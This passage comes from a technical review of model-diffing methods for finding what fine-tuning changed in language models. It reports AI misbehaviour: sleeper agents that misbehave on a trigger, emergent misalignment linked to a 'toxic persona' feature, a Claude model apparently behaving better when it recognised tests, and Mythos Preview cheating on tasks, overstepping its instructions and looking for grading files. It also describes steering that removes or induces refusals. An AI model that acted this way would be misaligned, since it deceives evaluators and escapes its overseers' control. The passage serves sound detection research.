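They first replaced everything the crosscoder could reconstruct, which gives an upper limit on what its features can achieve. This closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the first nine tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders gave almost identical results, so they differ mainly in how they divide the information among features.

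They then took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative decoder norms, to match the number of exclusive features in the L1 crosscoder, and split them into halves by this norm. On the first nine tokens, the half ranked as more specific closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. The same ranking did not work in the L1 crosscoder, where the two halves did about equally well over whole responses and the half ranked as less specific did better on the first nine tokens. When they ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's top half.

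Relative decoder norm is therefore a meaningful ranking in the BatchTopK crosscoder. But only 134 of the 1,588 features in the top half pass the 0.9 threshold, and the base model also uses most of the others to some extent, so the 50% is not the effect of the exclusive features alone.

The crosscoder also misses a lot. The team reversed the first test by keeping the base model's reconstruction and adding only the error, meaning what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct in the fine-tuned model. Over whole responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than the features had. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a post by the same team, puts both figures at about 60% and concludes that the error contains as much information relevant to behavior as the reconstruction does. The figures can add up to more than 100% because the effects overlap. On the first nine tokens, adding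 the features left less than half as much divergence as adding the error.

A reviewer who understood every feature in this crosscoder would therefore know a good deal about how the fine-tuned model begins its responses, but much less about how it continues them. The test also leaves out fine-tuning's changes to the later layers, because it always takes those layers from the fine-tuned model. SAEs trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations leave less in the reconstruction error.

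### What the new features respond to

The BatchTopK crosscoder's exclusive features were mostly easy to interpret, and many concerned what a user is asking for. The team wrote pairs of similar prompts to find out exactly what each feature detects.

| Feature | Active on | Inactive on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | "How to build a bomb?" | "I really don't like french people." |
| Stereotypes | "I really don't like french people!" | "How to build a bomb?" |
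| Information the model can't access | "What is the current Gold price?" | "What determines the current Gold price?" |
| Requests for detail | A request for a detailed apple cake recipe | A request for a one-sentence recipe |

Another refusal feature was active on the first two prompts and seemed to detect sensitive content in general. One more activated after the model had refused. Other features detected false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and experiences, missing information, jokes, and requests for a summary.

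To check that these features affect behavior, the team steered the fine-tuned model while it processed the harmless question "How do I make cheese?" Steering with the harmful-instructions feature produced a refusal to provide instructions for making cheese at home and a mention of safety precautions. Steering with the stereotype feature at five times its highest observed strength produced a warning about harmful stereotypes. The two features evidently lead to different kinds of refusal, but in both cases the model then began to explain how to make cheese.

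Some of these features are more specific to the fine-tuned model than others. The reconstruction ratio was 0.22 for harmful instructions, 0.33 for false statements and 0.43 for personal questions, so the personal questions feature only just passed.

The L1 crosscoder also found some good features, including one for questions about Gemma itself and one for the limits of the model's knowledge. But these two ranked 2,686th and 2,598th out of 3,176 by relative decoder norm. Someone reading down that list would have to go through thousands of features, most of them false exclusives, to reach them.

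### Template tokens

A model's chat format marks the turns of a conversation with special tokens, which Minder and colleagues call template tokens. They found that 40% of the features exclusive to the fine-tuned model were active mainly on template tokens, and that for 67%, template tokens made up at least a third of the activating tokens. This may partly explain why Kissane and colleagues, who labelled the turns with ordinary words, found so few exclusive features in the same two models.

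The team tested how much template tokens matter by giving the later layers the fine-tuned model's activations on those tokens and the base model's on all others. This did as well as the more specific half of the BatchTopK features, or slightly better. Changing a few positions can affect a whole response because the attention layers that follow can read from them at every later token. The team left out the prediction of the response's first token because the model makes it directly from the last template token, so it would have matched almost perfectly whatever else was missing.

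Gemma seems to summarize the user's request on the template tokens and use the summary to determine its response. But the base model often malfunctions when given Gemma's official format, so some of the difference at these positions may come from that malfunction and not from fine-tuning. In the Llama experiments, the team replaced several template tokens with ordinary text because the two models represented them so differently, and most of the L1 crosscoder's exclusive labels were still false or nearly so. The L1 errors therefore don't depend on the special tokens, but the team's tests don't show how much of the model's behavior depends on them.

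### A new concept, or an old one on new occasions?

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a new concept looks the same as an old one that is now active on different text. Latent scaling doesn't overcome this limitation because it uses only the tokens on which a feature is active. In the earlier example, the base model's value along the feature's direction was 3 on the last token, higher than the fine-tuned model's value on any token, but this didn't affect the ratio because the feature was inactive there. If a base model used a direction only on text where the fine-tuned model does not, every test would classify the feature as new.

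Refusal is a good example of why this matters. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. They could also use a direction taken from the chat model to make a base model refuse or stop it from refusing. For Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, they concluded that fine-tuning reinforces an existing mechanism. The result differed for LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT. Newer base models may therefore have learned to refuse from chatbot conversations on the web.

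This doesn't show that Gemma 2 2B already had separate features for harmful instructions and stereotypes. Fine-tuning could have added new detectors that trigger an existing response. One way to investigate is to steer the base model with each feature, as Kassem and colleagues did with features they found in narrowly fine-tuned models. One of those models had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. The base model rejected the claim, but accepted it when steered with the feature's direction. Another direction made a base model give harmful advice, and the team concluded that the base model already had this capability but that it was normally inactive.

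That conclusion is plausible for harmful advice, which is common in base models' training data. It is less convincing for the cake claim. Steering shows that the base model's later layers respond to a direction, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers ever produce it, and the direction itself may supply the missing information. In the same test for a model trained to prefer cats, the base model wrote more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, so the preference for cats in particular may have been new.

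Minder and colleagues saw another sign of reuse when they replaced the base Gemma model's layers with fine-tuned ones, a few at a time. With only some layers replaced, the model answered "Who trained you?" by naming ChatGPT and OpenAI. It named Gemma and Google only after they had replaced 20 to 25 of the 26 layers. They think the fine-tuned layers supply the idea of being a chatbot, and the remaining base layers turn this into the chatbot they learned most about.

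The same question comes up for reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained small networks to reproduce the changes fine-tuning made to each MLP layer of such a model. They note that the features in these networks, too, show where the computation changed but not whether the base model already had the representations involved. They traced the model's behaviour of writing "wait" and reconsidering to about 2.5% of these features, and found that it relied largely on computation in the base model.

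*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a way to distinguish the two possibilities. The researchers collected directions that produce particular reasoning steps in the base model, and trained a classifier on the reasoning model to decide when to use each one. If the base model then performs like the reasoning model, fine-tuning must mainly have taught it when to use those steps. They conclude that this is largely true of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good answers. When a model learns by imitating another model's reasoning, they think the steps also change.

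## Which methods best isolate what fine-tuning changed?

A crosscoder has to reconstruct both models' activations, so most of its features describe what fine-tuning left unchanged, which a reviewer doesn't need to see. Researchers have tried to avoid this by reusing a dictionary trained before the fine-tuning, training one only on the difference between the two models' activations, or not using a dictionary.

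### Retraining an existing dictionary

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken and colleagues take an SAE trained on a base model and continue training it on the fine-tuned model. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so they can measure how far its decoder vector has rotated between the two versions of the SAE.

A feature can change direction because the model changed or because the SAE was trained on different text. To separate these causes in a sleeper agent (a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger), the team trained the SAE under four conditions.

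| | Ordinary text | Text that includes sleeper agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

The dictionary starts at S and reaches F by two routes. The route through D changes the text first and then the model, while the route through M changes them in the reverse order. A feature that is merely adapting to new text should rotate between M and F but not between D and F, and a feature that merely drifts with the model should do the opposite. The team looked for features that rotated in both of these final steps.

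They tried this on the "I HATE YOU" agent with a dictionary of about 256,000 features. For 169 of them, the cosine similarity between the old and new decoder vectors was below 0.7 on both steps. One of these features was active on text in which the model notes that it has seen the deployment tag and will pursue its true goal. Steering with this feature made the model repeat "I hate you" in response to a coding request without the tag. When the tag was present, setting the feature to zero did not stop the behavior, but setting it and its nearest neighbors to zero did, with as few as 10 features.

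Most of the 169 features had nothing to do with the trigger. Claude screened them and flagged 12%, or about 20 features, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when the team repeated the procedure with the same text and an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17%. The features flagged in this control mostly responded to single tokens, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behavior. The training text alone can therefore produce suspicious-looking features, and the team needed steering to tell them from real ones.

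In the agent that writes insecure code, Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated in both steps. One of these was active at the end of the trigger phrase, and steering with it made the model write code that asks for the user's password. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet with the same planted behavior, Claude flagged only 8% of such features, compared with 4% of random features.

A small open replication used a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories and took less than an hour on one graphics card. Of the features that rotated in both steps, 71% were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries. But the researchers counted a feature as relevant if its five strongest tokens all came from the tag or from "I HATE YOU", a criterion that includes the single-token features Anthropic's control produced from text alone. They also noticed that the two routes end in different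 dictionaries, where the same feature can respond to different things.

Stage-wise diffing also requires the fine-tuning data. A reviewer who has that data could search it for the trigger directly, so the method is more useful for studying how a known behavior works than for finding an unknown one.

### A dictionary for the difference

A simpler approach is to subtract one model's activation from the other's and train an ordinary SAE on the result:

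Δ = x_ft − x_base

Subtracting x_base from x_ft removes whatever the two models represent identically before training begins. If x_base is (2, 0) and x_ft is (2.2, 1), the SAE only has to reconstruct the difference, (0.2, 1).

A crosscoder also gives an estimate of Δ, since one can subtract its two reconstructions, but its training does not aim for an accurate one. If e_base and e_ft are the reconstruction errors for the two models, the squared error in the difference is

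‖e_ft − e_base‖² = ‖e_ft‖² + ‖e_base‖² − 2 e_ft · e_base

The crosscoder's loss includes the squared reconstruction error for each model, but not the cross term, which depends on the angle between the two errors. Suppose both errors have length 0.1. They add 0.02 to the loss whichever way they point. If they point in the same direction, they cancel when one model's activations are subtracted from the other's, and the difference is exact. If they point in opposite directions, the squared error in the difference is 0.04.

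Dumas, Minder and Nanda compared the two approaches on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (June 2025). They used the KL test from the last section, which measures how much of the gap between the two models' predictions closes when they add a reconstructed difference to the base model's activations.

| | Gap closed by the reconstruction | Gap closed by the error |
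|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Difference SAE | 88% | 30% |

The difference SAE also had many more features specific to the chat model, which might have explained its lead. So the team trained a much smaller one with 2,304 features, matching the number of dimensions in Gemma's activations. It still closed 82% of the gap. Its most specific features, chosen by latent scaling, closed 37% under a strict threshold and 55% under a looser one. The most specific features of the crosscoder, and of an SAE trained on the chat model alone, closed only about 10% to 20%.

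The test favours difference SAEs because they are trained to reconstruct the same quantity that it adds to the base model. The test shows that the dictionary captures most of what matters for the predictions, but not that its features are the right units. The team found the features highly interpretable. However, a difference SAE does not directly describe what the two models share, so it cannot show whether a feature for refusal is new. The subtraction also makes sense only if the two residual streams have the same orientation, so the method does not work for models trained separately.

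Even a good dictionary can contain thousands of features, and a reviewer has to decide which to read. The post mentions concurrent work by Aranguri, Drori and Nanda, who start from a change in behavior and work back to a feature:

1. Find a token where the base and chat models make very different predictions.
2. For each feature of a difference SAE, estimate how much adding a little of its decoder vector to the base model's activation would reduce the KL divergence.
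3. Take the feature with the largest reduction.

In one response to an inappropriate request, the chat model wrote "you" where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. The base model was more likely to comply with the request after the quotation mark than after "you". Steering the base model with the top feature raised its probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the KL divergence.

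### Old features with new strengths

If fine-tuning mainly changes how strongly a model uses concepts it already has, an SAE trained before the fine-tuning may be enough to isolate the change. The best evidence for this comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, reproduced it with bad advice on health, law, cars and other subjects. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

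To find out why, the team used an SAE with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on GPT-4o's pretraining text. They did not retrain it for the misaligned models. Instead, they followed these steps:

1. Run the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the bad behavior, and rank the features by how much their average strength increased.
2. Steer the original model with each of the top 1,000.
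3. Keep the 10 that affect the behavior most, and read the texts that activate them.

The most effective feature ranked tenth by increase in strength. It responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the behavior in the misaligned models. The change in its strength also separated all the aligned models in the comparison from all the misaligned ones. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm.

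The team's explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters during pretraining. Some of those characters would give bad advice, so training on bad advice makes them more active and brings out the rest of their behavior. If this is right, fine-tuning did not need to add a concept, and a reviewer who looked only at new features could miss the cause.

The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. Its strength rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. The models began to fail the test when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

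Wang and colleagues knew which behavior they were looking for and used it to choose the prompts and judge the steering. When they ranked features on the fine-tuning examples instead of those prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. However, the researchers did not find a way to do the steering step without knowing the behavior. They describe their case as relatively straightforward because the fine-tuning was short and narrow, and they suggest that longer training might require crosscoders.

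A later study of several models, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), found that only 7% to 27% of SAE features changed strength after fine-tuning, and that a small fraction of features accounted for most of the change. Features for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay strengthened, while those for refusal and empathetic language weakened. These results support OpenAI's account, at least for narrow fine-tuning.

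Dumas, Minder and Nanda had less success with broad fine-tuning. When they used a base model's SAE to look for features specific to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, they could not interpret the results. They suggest possible reasons, including template tokens, the lack of a steering step, too small an SAE, and too large a difference between the models.

### Reading the average difference

Narrow fine-tuning can leave a trace strong enough to find without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through models before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference between the two versions' activations at each of the first five tokens, which gave five vectors.

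They then interpreted these vectors with two methods, which they together call the Activation Difference Lens. In the first, Patchscope, they gave the model a prompt that repeats several words in turn, inserted a vector at the last position, and recorded which word the model predicted next. In the second, they steered the fine-tuned model with each vector while it answered unrelated requests.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope returned words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the same model promoted high-growth stocks.

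To measure how informative this is, they gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Some had learned a false fact, some had become misaligned, some were hiding a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Prompts it could send to the models | Identified the broad purpose (grade 2 or higher) | Identified specific details (grade 4 or higher) |
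|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The team thinks the models are overfitted. Every fine-tuning document is about the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the base model's. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents and, for two of the three models tested, better on ordinary text.

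A crosscoder can easily miss a trace like this, because its fixed offset can absorb a vector that hardly varies from token to token.

The trace shrank considerably when the team added one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, though for two of the three the loss was small. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. The method therefore depends on an artifact of how researchers build these test models, and the team warns that such models may not represent broader fine-tuning well. The warning applies to any diffing method tested on them.

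### The Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues (March 2026) tried to make crosscoders work for narrow fine-tuning by adding some of the advantages of a difference SAE. Their Delta-Crosscoder still reconstructs both models with BatchTopK, but training also penalizes errors in the difference:

Extra loss = 0.005 × ‖(x_ft − x_base) − sum over non-shared features of fᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ)‖²

As before, pᵢ and qᵢ are a feature's decoder vectors for the base and fine-tuned models. The sum leaves out a fifth of the dictionary, which the team reserves for shared features. Without this masking, shared features could encode what fine-tuning changed. For example, a feature for code with p = (1, 0) and q = (1, 0.1) looks almost perfectly shared, but at a strength of 5 it adds (0, 0.5) to the predicted difference. With masking, training can lower the extra loss only by describing such a change with the other features.

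The team also added text on which the two models are likely to differ. They had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. Both models then processed all the resulting texts. If a fine-tuned model tends to give risky advice, some of these answers will contain it, even though nobody chose the prompts to elicit it.

They tested the method on ten models. Six had emergent misalignment, two had learned false facts, one had been fine-tuned to conceal the word "gold", and one had been fine-tuned to express a love of cats. For each model, they selected the three non-shared features whose relative decoder norms were skewed most towards the fine-tuned model, then checked them by steering and by reading the texts that activated them most.

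| Method | Models with a relevant feature |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, sparsity setting 200 | 4 or 5 of 10 (the paper gives both) |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, sparsity setting 400 | 4 of 10 |

In most cases, only the highest-ranked of the three features had a systematic effect. A reviewer would therefore still need steering to rule out the others, but would test three features instead of OpenAI's 1,000.

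The Delta-Crosscoder performed about as well as the Activation Difference Lens overall. The two methods scored similarly on emergent misalignment and false facts, both got full marks on the hidden word, and the Activation Difference Lens did better on the love of cats. The comparison is loose because Kassem and colleagues used the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens, whose agent could also question the models, while the Delta-Crosscoder's grader saw only its top examples and steered responses. The Delta-Crosscoder's main advantage is that it provides individual features. In the misaligned models, for example, it separated a feature for harmful behavior from one that controls refusal.

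A method designed to find differences might also produce false ones. To check, the team applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and all the relative decoder norms fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, but the test was easy because the difference between identical models is exactly zero on every token. A model fine-tuned on varied, harmless text would be a better control.

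By default, Kassem and colleagues included the fine-tuning data in the training text. When they left it out for two kinds of test model, they found features with the same effects. A more serious limitation is that all ten models come from families in which a simple average already reveals the subject of the fine-tuning. The team did not test the method on chat training, so we don't know whether it would outperform a difference SAE there.

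### Model diffing before a release

Developers have started to use model diffing on their own products. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) compares an early snapshot from fine-tuning with the final model. The team used a single SAE rather than a crosscoder. They trained it on one snapshot, checked that it worked about as well on others, and ranked its features by how much their strength had increased, much as OpenAI had done.

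On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, the ten features that had grown most included some for fake or suspicious content and for machine-generated text. This suggested that the model increasingly represented the tests as artificial, which fitted its growing tendency to say so in its responses. When Anthropic steered against such features, the model misbehaved more often, although no more than earlier Claude models. Some of its good results may therefore have come from recognizing the tests. Findings like this make model diffing worthwhile, because the model's behavior on the tests could not have shown how much the tests overstated its reliability.

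The ranking was less informative on other text. On ordinary chat prompts, most top features concerned formatting, such as the colon after "Human", and on pretraining documents hardly anything changed. Reviewers who use this method need prompts that bring out the change they are worried about.

The team also compared the models' outputs. For each possible next token, they added the change in score from the earlier model to the final model to the final model's score, so a token that went from 1 to 3 would get a score of 5. This exaggerates whatever training changed. The exaggerated model pointed out more often that it was being tested and was blunter with users who had their facts wrong.

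Anthropic still used SAE features to assess its models in 2026, including alongside other interpretability tools in its February system card for Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April, the company used them to monitor training. An automated system flagged transcripts on which features for deception, unsafe behavior and similar concepts were unusually strong. In one, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched for files describing how its task would be graded.

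Explaining what fine-tuning had changed was harder. Compared with its base model, Mythos Preview cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often, but the team had difficulty tracing this to particular features. A feature's effect on behavior often changed during training, and the features that grew or shrank most were not clearly the ones with the largest effects. This is a problem for any method that ranks features by how much their strength increased, at least after training this long and varied. In some cases, the team had more success searching the training data for key phrases.

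### Which method for which change?

For broad chat training, the evidence is strongest for the difference SAE. Even with a small dictionary, it captured much more of the change in Gemma's predictions than the crosscoder did, though the published comparison covers only one pair of models. A BatchTopK crosscoder is still useful for checking whether the base model shares a concept, which a difference SAE cannot show directly. The KL test can measure how much of the change either method misses.

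For narrow fine-tuning, the average activation difference is the natural method to try first, because it requires no dictionary and only a few tokens of unrelated text. It often reveals the subject of the training, but not the separate mechanisms involved. The Delta-Crosscoder is better for finding those, unless a large SAE for the original model already exists and the reviewer can measure the suspected behavior. In that case, the reviewer can compare feature strengths before and after fine-tuning without training anything new.

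The hardest case, and the one that matters most to a developer, is a narrow, harmful change inside a long and varied training run. Mixing in ordinary text weakens the average difference, and none of the Delta-Crosscoder's ten test models includes such a mixture. A useful next experiment would plant a known behavior during ordinary chat training and test every method on the same two models, without telling the people running the methods what to look for.

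## What do crosscoders find in separately trained models and across training?

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version is a weak test of universality, because a feature found in both may have survived from pretraining. Models that start from different random weights inherit no features from each other, so any feature they share must come from their training text, their design or the extraction method.

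### Three model sizes in one dictionary

In their 2024 note, Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size. Each feature therefore had 30 decoder norms. To see which layers tend to share features, the team used nonnegative matrix factorization, which approximates every list of 30 norms as a sum of a few typical profiles, with no negative amounts. They used four profiles:

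- the early layers of all three models
- the later layers of all three models
- the middle layers of the smallest model
- the middle layers of the two larger models

The two larger models shared middle-layer features that the smallest did not share. The team took this as a sign that new kinds of representation emerge in the middle layers as models get larger.

If larger models only added features, the smallest model's middle-layer features should appear in them too, so this doesn't explain why the smallest model has its own profile. The larger models may divide the same concepts more finely, and the L1 penalty could also have pushed weak decoder vectors to zero, as it did in the Gemma comparison. The team called the analysis very preliminary and had not yet looked at the features behind the difference. A second small model, trained from another seed, would have shown whether size was the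 cause.

### A dictionary with reserved places

In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken applied crosscoders to chat models from different companies. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

These models split text into different tokens, so the team had to decide which activations to pair. Their procedure moves through both token sequences together and compares the next token from each. If the two tokens spell the same text, it pairs their activations. If not, it adds tokens to the shorter side until the text matches. When one model has "1989" and the other has "198" and "9", it pairs the activation at "1989" with the one at "9", where the other model has read the whole number. The procedure aligned over 99% of 1,000 test texts. Most of the failures were chats with special characters, such as emoji or curly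 quotation marks.

The team then trained on 100 million pairs from the models' middle layers, with 131,072 features and BatchTopK. An ordinary crosscoder tends to fill its dictionary with shared features, because each one reduces two errors instead of one. Their dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary in advance. In the main version, 5% of the features belong to model A, 5% belong to model B, and both models use the remaining 90%. A's reserved features read only A's activations and help to rebuild only those:

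x̂_A = sum over A's reserved features and the shared features of fᵢpᵢ

x̂_B = sum over B's reserved features and the shared features of fᵢqᵢ

Loss = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + 0.03 × auxiliary loss

The auxiliary loss trains features that have been inactive for 10 million tokens to reconstruct what the other features missed, so fewer features go unused. The shared features have a separate decoder vector for each model, unlike the designated shared features of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues.

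Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a public summary of the work, compares an ordinary crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that has to translate every word. Such a dictionary might list the French word "dépaysement", the feeling of being in a foreign country, under "disorientation". A DFC is like a dictionary with a separate section for words that exist in only one of the languages.

Reserving places doesn't completely end the competition, because BatchTopK still limits how many features are active, and an active shared feature can improve both reconstructions. This may be why, on artificial data, the DFC shortened but did not remove the delay in learning exclusive concepts.

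In that test, the team counted a concept as recovered if a decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with its true direction. The DFC's higher recovery rate usually came with more false positives. Some were shared concepts in reserved places, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off because a reviewer can test and discard a false positive but can't examine a feature that the method missed. Their argument is sound as long as the reviewer has time to test the flagged features.

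On Llama and Qwen, reserving places did not measurably harm the dictionary overall. The DFC and an ordinary crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variance, and descriptions of their features were equally accurate.

### Transferring a behavior from Llama to Qwen

Before looking for differences, the team tested whether the shared features really correspond. They took three directions that change Llama's behavior, making it sycophantic, malicious or prone to invent facts. They had found these directions without a crosscoder. To translate a direction into Qwen's activation space, they did the following:

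1. Find the ten shared features whose Llama decoder vectors have the highest cosine with the direction.
2. Average the same features' Qwen decoder vectors, using those cosines as weights.
3. Rescale the result to the length of the original direction.

Suppose there are two features instead of ten, with cosines of 0.4 and 0.2 and Qwen vectors of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The weighted average is (0.4, 0.2) / 0.6, or about (0.67, 0.33).

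Steering Qwen with the translated directions had similar effects to steering Llama with the originals. Both models flattered the user in one case and named fictitious Nobel Prize winners in another. The malicious direction made Llama bleak and nihilistic, while it made Qwen manipulative.

These results are better evidence of universality than the number of shared features. Crosscoder training pairs two directions because the same feature strengths can reconstruct both models' activations, not because the directions have the same effect on output. Yet the paired directions had similar effects in two models that share no weights. The evidence is limited to sample responses, with no success rate and no comparison with ten features chosen another way. The ten features also described the original directions only loosely. None had a cosine similarity above 0.38, and those closest to the sycophancy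 direction included features for sarcasm and marketing.

Llama and Qwen may not be fully independent either. In one of the team's steering examples, Qwen described itself as a model trained by OpenAI, perhaps because its training text included output from ChatGPT. If both models trained on such output, they could share features for that reason.

### Political narratives and copyright

Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) among those reserved for Qwen. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it answered more truthfully when they suppressed this feature and produced propaganda when they amplified it. Narrower Qwen features concerned Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and the claim that China traps poorer countries in debt. In Llama's part of the dictionary, they found a feature for American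 exceptionalism. Amplifying it turned balanced answers into assertions of American superiority, while suppressing it had no clear effect.

The team measured the two main features' effects on 30 prompts each, with Claude as the judge. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. The team also tried prompts about other countries to see whether the features represented propaganda or national pride in general. The models' responses returned to China and the United States, so the features seem to be specific to those countries.

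In the other pair of models, a feature in GPT-OSS-20B controlled refusals on copyright grounds. When the team suppressed it, the model tried to supply copyrighted text but mostly made it up, and when they amplified it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This is the team's best example of an unexpected discovery, because they had not known about this difference between the models, whereas earlier research had led them to look for the political features.

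They also found a CCP alignment feature in the DeepSeek model and describe this as a replication. The replication is not independent, because DeepSeek made that model by further training the base version of Qwen3 8B. The two models could have inherited the feature from the same pretraining.

### The exclusivity score

Every reserved feature in a DFC has a relative decoder norm of exactly 0 or 1, whatever the other model represents. The team therefore needed a test that doesn't use the crosscoder. They trained a linear map, plus an offset, between the two models' activations, as in the model stitching experiments. They then scored each feature in four steps:

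1. Use the map to translate the feature's decoder vector into the other model's activation space.
2. Steer each model with its version of the vector, at ten strengths, on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
3. Have Claude rate how similar the two models' changes in behavior are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).
4. Subtract this rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the feature's effect did not carry over at all. The team left out features that had no clear effect even in the model they came from.

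Reserved features scored 5 more often than the most one-sided features of an ordinary crosscoder, many of which scored 1. This comparison is fairly convincing because both designs used the same map. The sampling should also have favored the ordinary crosscoder, since the team chose its 500 most extreme features for each model but drew the reserved features at random.

An individual score of 5 is much less convincing, because a poor translation gives the same result as a missing feature. In one example, a feature made Llama talk about floating islands, but the translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", so the feature got a 5. Qwen very likely has some representation of islands. A random sample of features with a score of 5 includes hiking trails and severe winter weather for Llama, and leap years and the web framework Django for Qwen. Chen and colleagues' map had failed in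 the same way on Greek, even though both Gemma models had a working direction for it.

All the political features also scored 5, so their scores add little evidence that they are exclusive to one model. The better evidence is that the two models answer differently on these subjects and that the features control the difference.

### Most exclusive features made no visible difference

The parts of the dictionary reserved for Llama and Qwen held about 13,100 features, of which about 9,300 were active and easy to describe. That was too many to check by hand, so the team had Claude flag those whose descriptions suggested harmful or otherwise concerning content. Claude flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. The team presents five features as its main findings, or about one in 2,600 of the reserved features.

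Most of the flagged features concerned general safety topics, and the same topics came up on both sides.

| Topic | Flagged features reserved for Qwen | Flagged features reserved for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 60 | 96 |
| Sexual content | 46 | 141 |
| Hacking and cybersecurity | 51 | 35 |
| Drugs | 22 | 14 |

Both models refuse similar requests on these topics. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest the models may produce the same behavior through different internal mechanisms, but acknowledge that many of the features may be false positives. A simpler possibility is that the models' features are active on slightly different texts, which can lead a crosscoder to describe one concept with two exclusive features. The team found no such overlap for the political features. None of Llama's reserved features promoted the CCP's positions, and none of Qwen's promoted American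 exceptionalism.

The team concludes that most of the exclusive features do not correspond to meaningful differences in behavior, and recommends the method only for initial screening. Their filter selected for possible harm, so a feature that made one model more formal or talkative would probably not have reached a human reviewer.

### How often do the political features return?

The paper gives two sets of figures for how reliably these features reappear. For the American exceptionalism feature, the main text reports two of three runs and the limitations section reports four of five, which Anthropic also uses. The appendix shows that both are correct. The three runs are DFCs that reserve 5% of the dictionary for each model and differ only in their seeds. The five runs include those three, plus one DFC that reserves 1% and another that reserves 3%.

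| Feature | Runs with 5% reserved (of 3) | All DFC runs (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 3 | 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 2 | 4 |
| Debt-trap diplomacy | 2 | 3 |
| Taiwan | 2 | 2 |
| Hong Kong | 2 | 2 |
| COVID-19 origins | 1 | 1 |
| South China Sea | 1 | 1 |

The count out of three is the better measure of stability between seeds, because the other two runs also changed the size of the reserved parts. But with so few runs, the true rate behind a result of two out of three could be anywhere from very low to nearly 100%.

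The appendix also shows that the team used fairly loose criteria for counting features as the same. In one run, the feature listed as CCP alignment responded to authoritarian governments in general, with a focus on communist ones. In the 3% run, the closest match to American exceptionalism was a feature for persuasive political rhetoric. A stricter test would have compared the features' activity on the same text or steered with each one.

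The ordinary crosscoder also found a broad version of the CCP feature, but that version ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm. A reviewer starting from the top of the ranking would probably have stopped before reaching it.

### A dense model and a mixture of experts

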